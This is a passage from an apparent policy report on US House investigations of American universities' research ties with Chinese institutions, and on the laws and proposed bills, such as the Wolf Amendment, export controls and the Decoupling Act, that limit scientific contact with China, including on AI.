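*DeepSeek Unmasked* had already recommended a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models, tighter chip controls and rewards for whistleblowers, and members have turned several of these ideas into bills. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, welcomed the new report for explaining what the United States risks by not competing seriously in cheap open models. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies will always ignore security for a lower initial cost. The bill of materials would at least help those that want to know what they are buying, as it would have shown Cursor's customers Moonshot AI's name.

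## What did the investigations of university partnerships find, and how did universities respond?

Joint university research involves much closer contact than downloading a Chinese model. Scientists who write a paper together may exchange data, code and unfinished ideas for months, and some train each other's students. The Select Committee began investigating these ties in 2023, usually with the House Education and Workforce Committee. Democrats co-signed the DeepSeek report, but Republicans have issued most of the reports on universities.

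The series began with the Select Committee's *CCP on the Quad* (2024), about research partly funded by the Pentagon. Three reports followed in September 2025. *Fox in the Henhouse* updated the Pentagon figures, *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025) covered the colleges that American universities run in China with Chinese partners, and *From Ph.D. to PLA* was about Chinese graduate students in the United States. (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.) In August 2026 the committee published *Compromised Independence*, about Harvard, with a summary headed *Select Committee Investigation* (2026).

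| Report | What the committee examined | Period | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CCP on the Quad* | 8,829 Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors, over 2,000 of them with defence-linked partners | 2014–2024 | Funding statements in the papers |
| *Fox in the Henhouse* | About 1,400 such papers, 700 to 800 of them with defence-linked partners | June 2023–June 2025 | Dimensions, a database of publications |
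| *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* | 21 high-risk joint institutes, eight of them since closed, and nearly 150 other partnerships | As of September 2025 | Public documents and inquiries to universities |
| *From Ph.D. to PLA* | Chinese graduate students at six universities | 2025 | The universities' own records |
| *Compromised Independence* | Harvard's funding, compliance and Chinese partners, with no headline count | Inquiry from May 2025 | Internal documents and interviews |

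### Counting papers

For both Pentagon reports, the committee looked for papers whose authors thanked an American military funder and included someone at a Chinese institution. In *Fox in the Henhouse* the work went roughly like this:

1. Dimensions, a database that the company Digital Science runs, records where a paper's authors work and which grants they acknowledge. The investigators used it to find papers with both Pentagon support and a Chinese co-author.
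2. They checked which of the Chinese institutions had ties to the armed forces or the arms industry.
3. They identified the grants that the authors had acknowledged, and the committee publicised what those grants were worth in total.
4. For the case studies, they read Chinese-language sources about the laboratories and the co-authors.

Published accounts of the results differ slightly. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), cited more than 1,400 papers, more than $2.5 billion in funding and about 800 papers with Chinese defence entities. The report itself cited "over 700" such papers and over 300 grants, while AP's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* put the number of grants at about 700. A week later, the committee's *In New Report, Moolenaar and Walberg Identify More University Partnerships*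 (2025) described the 800 papers as direct collaboration with "Chinese military entities".

That description is too strong. The committee's category, "China's defense research and industrial base", includes not only military academies and weapons makers but also about 60 universities that a defence agency helps to supervise, among them Tsinghua and Peking University. A paper written with a computer scientist at Tsinghua, the hub of CnAISDA, therefore counts the same as one written with a missile laboratory.

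The $2.5 billion figure includes the full value of any grant that supported at least one paper with a Chinese co-author, so it does not measure the cost of the joint work. A single grant can support a laboratory for several years and lead to dozens of papers. The total averages about $1.8 million for each of the 1,400 papers, far more than a typical paper costs. The committee acknowledged in a footnote that many of the grants began before June 2023.

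The method gives good evidence that an American with Pentagon funding and a scientist at a Chinese institution were named as co-authors on the same paper. It doesn't show who did which part or whether they shared anything restricted. It also doesn't show whether American money paid for any of the Chinese author's work, because co-authors usually thank all their funders in one paragraph. The papers are public, and AP noted that federal law did not prohibit the collaborations.

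COGR, an association of American research universities, relays another objection, that the address on a paper isn't always where the author worked while doing the research, because publication is slow and authors change jobs. COGR's members receive the grants in question and so have an interest in defending them, but the point is easy to check, and it matters a great deal in the committee's first example.

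The count can also be too low, because some Chinese defence laboratories leave the words "national defence" out of their English names, and an author can leave a funder or a second job off a paper. The committee cited a study in which the Naval Criminal Investigative Service concluded that researchers fail to report most such collaboration or report it wrongly.

AI is a fairly small part of these findings. In *CCP on the Quad*, the committee sorted the 8,829 papers into 16 fields and put 695, or 8%, under AI and autonomy. Materials science had 2,194 papers and biology 1,759, while hypersonics, which the committee mentions often, had 17. The committee called the fields, which include renewable energy, "strategic technologies", but the 16 totals add up to exactly 8,829, so every paper it found was assigned to one of them.

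The committee has kept using the method. Digital Science (2025) confirmed that Dimensions data also underlies *Containment Breach*, the committee's December 2025 report on the Energy Department, which covered about 4,350 papers according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress investigates NASA over funding ‘bilateral collaboration’ with CCP*. In March 2026 Moolenaar applied the method to two universities that the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds to help others with research security. The NSF had awarded $50 million to the University of Washington and about $17 million to Texas A&M. In *Moolenaar Demands the National Science Foundation Suspend Award Funding for Texas A&M* (2026), he asked the NSF to pause the money because researchers at both universities had collaborated with scientists affiliated with the Chinese military. The count alone can't show whether the two universities were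 careless or whether almost any large research university would fail the same test.

### An AI paper with Navy money

The first case study in *Fox in the Henhouse* covers AI research funded by the Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and NASA. The Navy grant, which runs through 2026, was for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems". The Army grant, which runs from August 2023 to August 2026, was for strategies to protect and manipulate information in the presence of an adversary.

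In 2025, scientists from the University of Texas at Austin, Arizona State University and two Chinese universities, Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong, published a paper with this support. Beihang is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with deep roots in the arms industry, and the Commerce Department put it on an export blacklist in 2001. Shanghai Jiao Tong is one of the universities the defence agency helps supervise. The committee wrote that the paper's methods have direct uses in autonomous systems, electronic warfare, cyber defence and intelligence gathering. It added that the work might breach the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from bilateral cooperation with China without special permission.

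The paper is mathematical, and Duan, Savas and colleagues had posted a version of it, *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes* (2021), more than three years earlier. A Markov decision process models a situation in which someone chooses actions and chance partly decides what happens next. Suppose two such models have the same possible situations and actions but different probabilities, and nobody knows which one is true. Only some ways of acting will reveal which. An online shop faces this problem when it tries to work out what kind of customer it has from the customer's reactions to its recommendations.

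Duan and colleagues measured how hard the two models are to tell apart with a quantity called the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

B(t) = Σ √(P₁(h) × P₂(h))

Here *h* is a possible history of actions and outcomes up to step *t*, P₁ and P₂ are its probabilities under the two models, and the sum is over all such histories. B is 1 if the models give every history the same probability, and 0 if no history is possible under both. The chance of picking the wrong model shrinks to zero exactly when B does. The main result is an efficient algorithm that decides whether any way of acting will achieve this and, if so, finds one. Besides the shop, the paper's examples include medical decisions and detecting intruders in a computer network, so the committee had some basis for its point about cyber defence.

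None of the five authors gave a Chinese address in 2021. Three were at Texas, one was at Arizona State and one was at Oxford. Two of them had probably taken jobs in China by the time the paper came out in 2025. The Army grant began 20 months after the early version appeared, so it can't have paid for the original work, though it may have paid for revisions.

The Navy would still have good reason to ask questions, because people take their skills with them when they move and a collaboration can continue afterwards. But the records look more like a change of jobs than a project that Texas and Beihang set up together. The military use is also the committee's inference. Markov decision processes are a standard tool in many fields, and the committee cited no evidence that the PLA had used this result, which anyone could have downloaded since 2021.

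The committee has much stronger evidence outside AI. A Duke University professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research for years co-directed a laboratory with Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons. The laboratory studied aerodynamics relevant to hypersonic flight. Two of the Chinese collaborators had studied under the professor at Duke, and both list Chinese defence projects with partly blanked-out titles. The committee also obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering that credits a different American professor's 12-year partnership with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons. If the document is genuine, a Chinese state body itself claimed that the partnership had a military benefit, which could not be established by counting papers.

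The committee also found that the Pentagon did not monitor grants after awarding them, even where it had demanded safeguards. According to *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*, the department responded in December 2025 by deciding to stop funding fundamental research at companies on its own list of Chinese military companies and to set up a shared repository of risk reviews.

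### The joint institutes

A joint institute is a college in China that an American university runs with a Chinese one, and it often awards American degrees. The committees examined three in *CCP on the Quad*: Berkeley's with Tsinghua, Georgia Tech's with Tianjin University, and the University of Pittsburgh's with Sichuan University. Their main concern was Chinese control, because joint institutes operate under Chinese law, have boards with Chinese majorities, and get most of their money from Chinese sources. The Shenzhen government had provided more than $220 million for the Berkeley institute by 2018. Georgia Tech contributed $28,000 to its institute, which received over $8.5 million in start-up funding.

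The committees' best example of technology moving through one of these institutes involves lasers. A Berkeley researcher held a Pentagon fellowship until 2014, co-founded the Tsinghua partnership in 2015 and started a company in China, Berxel, in 2018. Berxel sells the kind of laser the researcher had explored with the fellowship's support. The researcher's team filed its early patents through the University of California and later ones through Berxel. The committees said Berxel's products had potential military uses, but the commercial benefit to China is clear.

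After what the committees called months of productive engagement, Georgia Tech decided to close its institute and scale back its partnership with Tianjin University, which is on the Commerce Department's blacklist. Berkeley told the committees shortly before publication that it had begun "relinquishing all ownership" of its institute. Pittsburgh's institute had closed by the time of the 2025 report. Moolenaar praised Georgia Tech's decision and urged other universities to follow it, according to The College Fix's *Alarming House report warns of China’s tie to U.S. universities*. Virginia Foxx, who then chaired the Education and Workforce Committee, wanted universities with Chinese partnerships to "cut all ties". House investigators later told AP that they wanted to end only collaborations with links to the Chinese military and its research base.

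By September 2025 the committee had listed eight closed institutes: those three, plus institutes of the University of Michigan, the University of Illinois, Oakland University, the University of Detroit Mercy and Eastern Michigan University. In October it posted a fuller list of universities that had ended partnerships of various kinds.

The committee's pressure probably had a lot to do with the eight closures. It had identified 21 high-risk institutes and opened direct inquiries into nine of them. Eight of the nine closed, and Duke's campus in Kunshan remained under investigation. The other 12 all appeared to be still open. The committee chose which nine to pursue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap in closures is hard to explain without the inquiries.

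Several of the universities that closed their institutes also had valuable ties to the federal government. Georgia Tech hosts a research centre that supports the Pentagon, Berkeley has ties to an Energy Department laboratory, and three of the others hold cybersecurity designations from the National Security Agency. The committee thinks China targeted them for the expertise behind these ties. The ties would also explain why the universities gave in, since a college in Shenzhen is worth much less to Georgia Tech than its work for the Pentagon. The SAFE Research Act, which the House had just attached to the NDAA, would have put funding for such work at risk.

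Scrutiny continued even after a university closed its institute. In May 2026 Georgia Tech received one of a new round of letters about foreign influence, which the committee announced in *Chairmen Moolenaar, Cassidy, Walberg, and Banks Sound Alarm on Chinese Communist Party* (2026). The committee had also begun scrutinising nearly 150 less formal partnerships with defence-linked institutions, ranging from a submarine engineering programme between the University of Houston and Dalian Maritime University to ordinary joint degrees. A degree course taught in China carries a different risk from a shared laboratory, but the committee argues that teaching at this scale still gives China lasting access to American expertise.

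### The universities' defence

For *From Ph.D. to PLA*, the committee asked Carnegie Mellon, Illinois, Maryland, Purdue, Southern California and Stanford about their Chinese students. It found former students of the Seven Sons and other defence-linked universities at all six. One university employed 1,139 Chinese graduate students and paid 402 of them from federal grants or contracts. At another, half of the Chinese doctoral students worked on federally funded projects.

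The committee overinterpreted these figures. It wrote that the 402 students were doing "sensitive research", but the university had reported only how it paid them and which colleges they belonged to. The committee also objected that Chinese students at one university supplied just 0.2% of its net tuition revenue from doctoral programmes. American universities commonly waive tuition for doctoral students in science and pay them to do research, whatever their nationality, so the figure is weak evidence about Chinese students in particular. Attending a defence-linked university is also not the same as working for the PLA. The finding about the Seven Sons is more serious, because a 2020 presidential order was meant to keep out many graduate researchers with that background.

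Universities broadly defended their admissions and their partnerships. One told the committee through its lawyers that all its research money from national security agencies paid for "fundamental or open" work. Fundamental research is work that scientists intend to publish, and federal policy has long left it unrestricted unless it is classified. University officials said they relied on the State Department, which issues visas, to judge whether a student was a security risk.

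The committee answered that a collaboration can be legal and still unwise. In its view, the most valuable parts of joint research are raw data, failed experiments, access to a laboratory and early knowledge of what is about to work, none of which appear in journals. This is plausible, because difficult experiments are often hard to repeat from a published description. But if the committee is right, its count of published papers is a poor guide to how much of this knowledge reached China.

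Illinois did the most to meet the committee's concerns. It ended dozens of agreements with Chinese universities, and the committee held it up as an example.

### Harvard

The Harvard inquiry began in May 2025 with a demand for internal documents about Chinese partnerships, some of which involved Pentagon-funded research. The Trump administration was already in a broad dispute with the university, and Higher Ed Dive reported that federal agencies had ended or frozen over $2.6 billion of Harvard's funding.

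This time the committees reviewed thousands of pages of internal documents and interviewed Harvard staff on the record, which gave them more insight into how a university makes decisions than a database can. Their strongest evidence concerns Harvard Global, a non-profit that Harvard set up. Its website offered to handle transactions where Harvard itself was "unable to accept the sponsor’s terms due to legal or financial reasons". The committees concluded that its apparent purpose was to avoid the law on disclosing foreign money. Harvard removed the sentence after the committees sent it a draft of the report. The episode is awkward for Harvard, but it doesn't show that any particular gift went undisclosed.

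Other findings are less solid. The committees wrote that a Chinese paramilitary group under American sanctions had "potentially" attended a public health seminar, and that a senior compliance official would not categorically rule out research with the Chinese military. In the full text, published by the House Education and Workforce Committee, they also criticised Harvard for taking no action against a person who had used force on a protester during an ambassador's talk. The committees' summary of their main findings mentions no AI project. They mostly advised Harvard to centralise its research security and vet partners more carefully.

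### Inquiries into named AI researchers

Song-Chun Zhu is the clearest case of Congress pursuing an individual AI scientist. Zhu taught at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from 2002 and became a leading figure in computer vision. In 2020 he moved to China, where he founded the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which aims to build AI with human-like general abilities. In January 2024 the Select Committee (2024) and Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked UCLA, the NSF and the Pentagon for documents. They were following up a *Newsweek* investigation, which found that projects led by Zhu had received at least $30 million in federal grants. One project received $1.2 million from the Navy in 2021, after he had moved to China.

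Zhu is evidently also the unnamed "Researcher 2" of *CCP on the Quad*, where the committees added detail:

- Zhu founded an institute near Wuhan in 2004 that shared students and visitors with the UCLA laboratory and took part in a Chinese state programme for advanced technology.
- Zhu joined several Chinese talent programmes, which recruit scientists from abroad, while receiving American grants.
- A start-up that drew on Zhu's NSF-funded work moved to China and raised more than $60 million from state-owned companies. Its patents cover robots and the recognition of pedestrians across different cameras.
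- BIGAI recruited former members of the UCLA laboratory, and its staff have co-written at least seven recent papers with American military funding.

UCLA replied that Zhu had received no outside research funding through the university since going on unpaid leave in November 2020, and had formally retired in 2022. This is compatible with *Newsweek*'s finding if colleagues carried on the Navy project. McKenzie (2024) reported in *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* that the Pentagon had told *Newsweek* the grants involved many researchers. The NSF had said it learned of the risks only near the end of Zhu's funding.

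Zhu's case is the committee's best on AI. He has publicly compared the importance of BIGAI's mission to that of China's early nuclear and satellite programme, so the committee did not have to infer its strategic purpose. The committee cited no evidence that Zhu took anything restricted, but his three decades of federally funded experience now serve a Chinese state project because he moved to China. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes Zhu's circumstances as "not atypical" and cites Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive who joined Tsinghua. Stricter rules on co-authorship would not have kept either of them in the United States, and might even have encouraged them to leave. NDTV's *Leading AI Expert Song-Chun Zhu Relocates To China Amid US-China Tech Rivalry*, which summarises an article in *The Guardian*, lists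 American scrutiny among the reasons for Zhu's move, alongside China's heavy investment.

AI safety research hardly appears in these investigations. The AI work in the Pentagon case studies concerns planning, robot swarms, computer vision and machine learning across many computers, not the testing or control of advanced models. In May 2025 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi in fact asked for a bigger role for the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, in helping the government understand and prepare for China's progress (*House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 2025).

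However, the committee's method does not exempt safety research or count it separately, so the 695 AI papers may include some. If an American with a Pentagon grant wrote a paper with a Tsinghua colleague on detecting deceptive models, Dimensions would record the grant and the Tsinghua address, and the committee would count the paper as a collaboration with China's defence research base.

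## What rules already limit official and federally funded contact with Chinese scientists?

Most of the contact the Select Committee objects to is legal. Existing rules restrict some American institutions much more than others. The strictest rule applies to NASA and to OSTP, the White House science office, but not to CAISI, the office with the most to discuss with Chinese specialists in AI testing.

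### The Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, put a rider limiting contact with China into the April 2011 spending law while he chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA and OSTP. Wolf had long opposed cooperation with China because of its human rights abuses, according to *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China*, and he wanted Congress to authorise any cooperation before officials took even the first steps. The rider, known as the Wolf Amendment, expires with the law that contains it, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

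The latest full version is section 526 of a spending law that President Trump signed on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), still covers both NASA and OSTP. Neither may use the law's money for any policy, programme, order or contract to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with the Chinese state or a company that Chinese owners control. A separate clause forbids spending on Chinese officials' visits to NASA facilities.

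Congress can pass a law that authorises a particular activity. Otherwise the agency has to use an exception that was not in the original rider of April 2011:

1. It consults the FBI.
2. It certifies that the activity poses "no risk" of passing China any technology, data or other information that matters to national or economic security.
3. It also certifies that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.
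4. At least 30 days beforehand, it sends the certification to the FBI and to the Appropriations Committees of both chambers, with the purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time.

The committees do not have to approve the activity, but they have 30 days to object. Having to certify "no risk" is probably the bigger obstacle. An official might comfortably certify that for a discussion of old moon rocks, but would find it harder for a discussion of how to test advanced AI models, where even a question can reveal what the questioner is worried about. The 30-day period would also be a problem after an accident, when the two sides might need to talk the same day.

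The rider restricts only work done "bilaterally", so it generally does not cover meetings of many countries. In 2013 NASA staff read it too broadly and turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on distant planets at a NASA centre in California. Wolf wrote to say that his law did not require this, because it restricted dealings with the Chinese government and Chinese companies, not with individual Chinese scientists who did not represent them. NASA then let the astronomers apply again.

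CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which the rider does not mention. Another provision of the same law, section 532, does reach it:

| Agency | Restriction on bilateral work with China | Quarterly report to Congress on staff travel to China |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | Yes | Yes |
| OSTP | Yes | No |
| Commerce Department, including CAISI | No | Yes |
| National Science Foundation | No | Yes |

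A CAISI scientist could therefore fly to Beijing to meet members of CnAISDA without certifying anything to the FBI under this law. But Commerce would have to report the trip and its purpose to the committees that decide CAISI's budget. If the same people met in Singapore, section 532 would not require a report.

The law's funding year ended on 30 September 2026. On 1 September, Congress passed a stopgap that funds the government until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), and Trump signed it (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*). Stopgaps normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the Wolf Amendment almost certainly still applies. It will probably also be in the next full spending law, because a draft the House Appropriations Committee (2026) published in April repeats both provisions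 word for word.

### The $3,500 dispute

OSTP ignored the rider three weeks after it became law. On 6 May 2011 its director, John Holdren, met Wan Gang, China's science minister, in Washington for a "dialogue on innovation policy". OSTP said one aim was to persuade China to drop procurement and intellectual property policies that hurt American companies. On 8 May the office gave a dinner for the visitors, with six invited guests from each country. Over the next two days Holdren spoke several times, including on cooperation in climate science, at a much larger meeting that the State and Treasury Departments organised. OSTP put the cost at about $3,500 for the dinner and the time of nine employees.

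The day after the meetings ended, Wolf asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, whether OSTP had broken the law. GAO ruled in October, in decision B-321982, that it had. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, explained the reasoning to a House subcommittee the next month. The rider's meaning was plain, and OSTP did not deny having done what it prohibited. Because Congress had made no money available for bilateral work with China, the $3,500 OSTP spent also violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has made available.

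OSTP argued in its defence that the rider was unconstitutional. GAO declined to consider this argument because it leaves such questions to the courts and applies a law as written until a court strikes it down. GAO knew of no court that had reviewed the rider.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice executive agencies treat as binding, had already taken OSTP's side. In the Department of Justice's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology* (2011), dated three weeks before GAO's decision, it argued roughly as follows:

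- The Constitution gives the president the exclusive power to conduct diplomacy. That includes deciding when to talk to a foreign government, what to talk about and whom to send.
- Congress controls spending, but it cannot use a spending condition to take away a power that it could not take away directly.
- Talks with Chinese officials about science policy are diplomacy. The president may therefore send the director of OSTP, and may have good reasons to, since a well-known scientist with a White House title shows that the subject matters.
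- The rider remains valid for work that is not diplomatic.

Both arguments are coherent, but they address different questions: GAO considered what the law said, while the Justice Department considered whether Congress had the power to enact it. The Justice Department's answer warrants some caution because the department was advising the executive branch on the executive's own powers. GAO works for Congress, so it is hardly neutral either. No court appears to have settled the matter since.

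Congress could respond through OSTP's budget without going to court. In July, before either opinion came out, House appropriators approved $3 million for the office, less than half of its existing $6.6 million, and complained of "a lack of respect" for Congress, according to Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP*. The final law gave OSTP $4.5 million. Budgets were tight that year, so the China meetings may not explain the whole $2.1 million cut, which was 600 times what OSTP had spent on them. Wolf also asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren "to full account", SpaceNews reported. The department was unlikely to do so, because its own lawyers had told OSTP that it could hold such meetings.

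### Deciding whether to attend

An OSTP official who accepted a Chinese ministry's invitation to a bilateral meeting on AI accidents could face discipline under the Antideficiency Act, and fines or prison if the violation was knowing and wilful. Prosecution is unlikely, because the Justice Department would have to charge someone who had followed its own advice. The more realistic risk is that a committee chairman asks GAO for a ruling, GAO finds a violation, as it did in 2011, and Congress cuts the office's next budget.

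The Justice Department's argument protects people whom the president has chosen to conduct diplomacy. An official with clear instructions from the White House fits that description well, but one who accepts an invitation from Tsinghua on their own initiative may not.

The Justice Department's opinion protects a good deal of technical contact. Holdren had asked whether he could meet Chinese officials and technical experts about emergencies such as the Fukushima nuclear accident, then still under way, and the department called discussing a joint response a "quintessential" diplomatic activity. Discussing a response to a serious AI accident would presumably qualify too. The opinion also protects preparation, travel, translation, meals and small gifts. OSTP may also support a working group of experts from companies and universities, as long as the group supplies information that the diplomats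 need.

Protection becomes doubtful once the two sides move from discussing an agreement to carrying it out. The department's example was a conference where American businesses would work out how to meet energy efficiency targets that OSTP had negotiated with China. Congress could refuse to fund OSTP's part in that conference. By the same reasoning, OSTP staff could talk with Chinese officials about a shared test for dangerous models, and could study how well an earlier test had worked in order to plan the next round of talks. Running the test with a Chinese laboratory every month would be harder to call diplomacy. The legal risk therefore rises as contact becomes more practical, though practical contact might do the most for safety.

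The certification procedure is safer than the route Holdren had, because an official who certifies honestly complies with the rider even on GAO's reading. The administration can also send officials from the State Department or Commerce. The rider does not cover either department, so the government talks that followed the 2026 summit do not depend on it. But excluding OSTP means the president's science adviser does not take part, and the Chinese side may notice the absence.

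### The science agreement

The rider restricts OSTP, which an older agreement with China named as the American coordinator of scientific cooperation. President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, signed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. It was the two governments' first major agreement and was partly meant to counter the Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). Both governments promised to encourage contact between their agencies and universities. By 2011 they had added separate arrangements on subjects such as health, agriculture and nuclear safety.

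Presidents have renewed the agreement, usually every five years, without a vote, because it is not a treaty that needs the Senate's approval. Opponents in Congress could only press the administration to let it lapse. In June 2023 Gallagher, then chairman of the Select Committee, and nine other House Republicans urged the State Department to let it lapse. They argued that Beijing would use the agreement to help its armed forces, and pointed to a joint weather project that had launched instrument-carrying balloons in 2018, five years before a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States. Weather balloons are ordinary scientific equipment, but the lawmakers' broader point was that officials had been slow to ask how else joint projects might be used.

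The agreement's supporters also said that it no longer reflected American policy towards China, according to the Congressional Research Service. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), which favours cooperation, concedes that China has probably gained more from the agreement over the years. But it argues that the United States now has more to learn, because China leads in several fields. Someone who accepts both points could reasonably prefer a revised agreement to none.

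The Biden administration extended the old text for six months at a time while it negotiated, then let it lapse in August 2024. On 13 December, five weeks before Trump took office, it signed a new five-year version over Republican objections, as Martina and Brunnstrom (2024), in *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China*, reported. The new text is much narrower:

- It covers only basic research between the two governments. A State Department official gave earthquake sensor data as an example, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).
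- It excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies, as McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, reported. These include AI and quantum computing, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*.
- American agencies must review proposed cooperation among themselves first.
- It adds provisions on researchers' safety, on settling disputes and on sharing data in both directions, according to the South China Morning Post.

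The agreement excludes AI, but this does not make cooperation on AI illegal, because the agreement is a framework that makes some cooperation easier. The two governments could write a separate arrangement to compare methods for testing AI models. Someone could also argue that testing a model for dangerous behaviour is different from developing AI, but they would have to defend that argument in the review by other agencies, any of which might answer that developers can also use a good test to learn what to improve. American officials should probably assume that they cannot rely on the agreement for AI safety work.

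University and company researchers get even less from the agreement. China IPR regrets that the new version leaves out the private sector, whose participants are often more exposed than officials when relations are bad. It calls the agreement a "narrow and weak bridge", though better than none. It also notes press reports in April 2025 that the State Department planned to close the office responsible for such agreements. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* says the department had published the new text that month and hardly anyone noticed.

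### Rules for funded researchers

Most American AI researchers don't work for NASA or the White House, and no general law forbids them to collaborate with Chinese colleagues. But the NDAA for 2021 requires applicants for federal research grants to list all their current and expected research support, from any country. Federal agencies count in-kind support, such as laboratory space or a visiting student paid by someone else. They also ask about other appointments, including unpaid and honorary ones, so an applicant must report an honorary chair at a Chinese university. Writing a paper with a Chinese colleague does not in itself count as foreign support.

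An agency that learns of such a tie may ask for changes to the project or refuse the grant. GAO examined how five funding agencies carry out these security reviews and recommended that each check whether its safeguards reasonably ensure nondiscrimination. NASA and the National Institutes of Health agreed, the NSF said it would consider the recommendation, the Energy Department disagreed, and the Pentagon did not comment. These safeguards matter particularly to researchers of Chinese descent, who have more reason than most to worry that a reviewer will misread an innocent connection.

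The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 goes beyond disclosure. It bars participants in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from federally funded research projects. A programme generally meets the definition if it has both of these features:

- It offers the researcher money or other benefits in return for something improper or compromising. Examples are handing over intellectual property without permission, recruiting colleagues, hiding the arrangement from an American employer, or signing a contract that is almost impossible to leave.
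- Its sponsor is China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, an institution based in one of them, or a programme or university on a Pentagon list.

Song-Chun Zhu, the UCLA scientist who joined Chinese talent programmes while receiving American grants, would face this rule if he applied today. Whether it disqualified him would depend on what the contracts required. Under the act, agencies also may not prohibit scholarly presentations, publications, international conferences or open and reciprocal research exchanges, unless other laws restrict the information. This protection does not apply if an institution or talent programme on the Pentagon's list funds, organises or manages the activity.

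Export controls apply whether or not the researcher has a grant. The Commerce Department's rules cover technical knowledge and software as well as goods, so an American can export something by emailing a file to Shanghai. Explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in an Ohio laboratory can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export", unless that person has permanent residence.

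Many AI safety methods are too ordinary to need an export licence for China in general, but Americans usually need one to send anything the export rules cover to an organisation on the Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List. In March 2025 Commerce added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, to the list. An American company would need legal advice before sending the academy its private software for testing models.

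The fundamental research exclusion removes most academic work from these controls. A 1985 directive by President Ronald Reagan set the policy of leaving such work unrestricted unless it is classified or a law restricts it. Under the Commerce rules, research qualifies if scientists would ordinarily publish the results and share them widely, and if the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. The export rules do not cover knowledge and software that come out of such research and that the researchers intend to publish, so an American can share them even with an organisation on the Entity List. Authors may also send a draft to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers if they intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it.

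The exclusion covers only the results of research. A controlled chip remains controlled when a professor uses it for open research, and so does confidential software that a company lends to the project. The exclusion also does not override the other rules. If an American and a Tsinghua colleague plan to publish a paper on how to detect deceptive models and have accepted no restrictions, the export rules should not prevent this. The American must also disclose any Chinese support if they have an NSF grant. If Tsinghua pays the American a salary, the contract needs checking against the ban on malign talent programmes. NASA funding is the hardest case, because NASA applies the Wolf Amendment's restriction to its grant recipients, and a two-country project with a Chinese state university would probably breach it without a certification.

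Researchers can thus share published AI safety work fairly freely, and the legal difficulty is mostly with work they choose not to publish. For example, a company may have a set of prompts that reliably gets its model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Chinese developers could use those prompts to test their own models, but a responsible company would not publish them, so it could not rely on the exclusion to share them.

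## What would the proposed laws on Chinese AI forbid?

American professors can usually publish AI research with Chinese colleagues legally today. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, proposed by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would outlaw nearly all joint AI research with Chinese institutions. Two House bills, the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) and the *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), and the *China FIREWALL Act of 2026* deal only with what federal agencies use.

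Moolenaar wrote two measures on research money. He offered the SAFE Research Act as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), and after it failed he introduced the narrower *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026). The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* targets foreign companies that distil American models.

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed by January.

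| Bill | Main sponsors | Whom it binds | Consequence of a breach | Exceptions | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling Act (S. 321) | Hawley (R) | Americans, permanent residents, companies, universities | Fines up to $1 million for a person or $100 million for an organisation; loss of federal money | None for research | Senate Judiciary Committee, January 2025 |
| No DeepSeek Act (H.R. 1121, S. 765) | Gottheimer (D), LaHood (R) | Federal agencies | None stated | Police work, national security, security researchers | In committee |
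| No Adversarial AI Act (H.R. 4142) | Moolenaar (R), Krishnamoorthi (D) | Federal agencies | None stated | Research, testing, counterterrorism, critical functions | In committee |
| SAFE Research Act | Moolenaar (R) | Research agencies, universities and their researchers | Loss of federal funding | National security waiver | Dropped from the NDAA, December 2025 |
| Securing Innovation Act (H.R. 8901) | Moolenaar (R), Banks (R) | Anyone working under a federal research award | None stated | Waiver for national security or essential science | House Science Committee, May 2026 |
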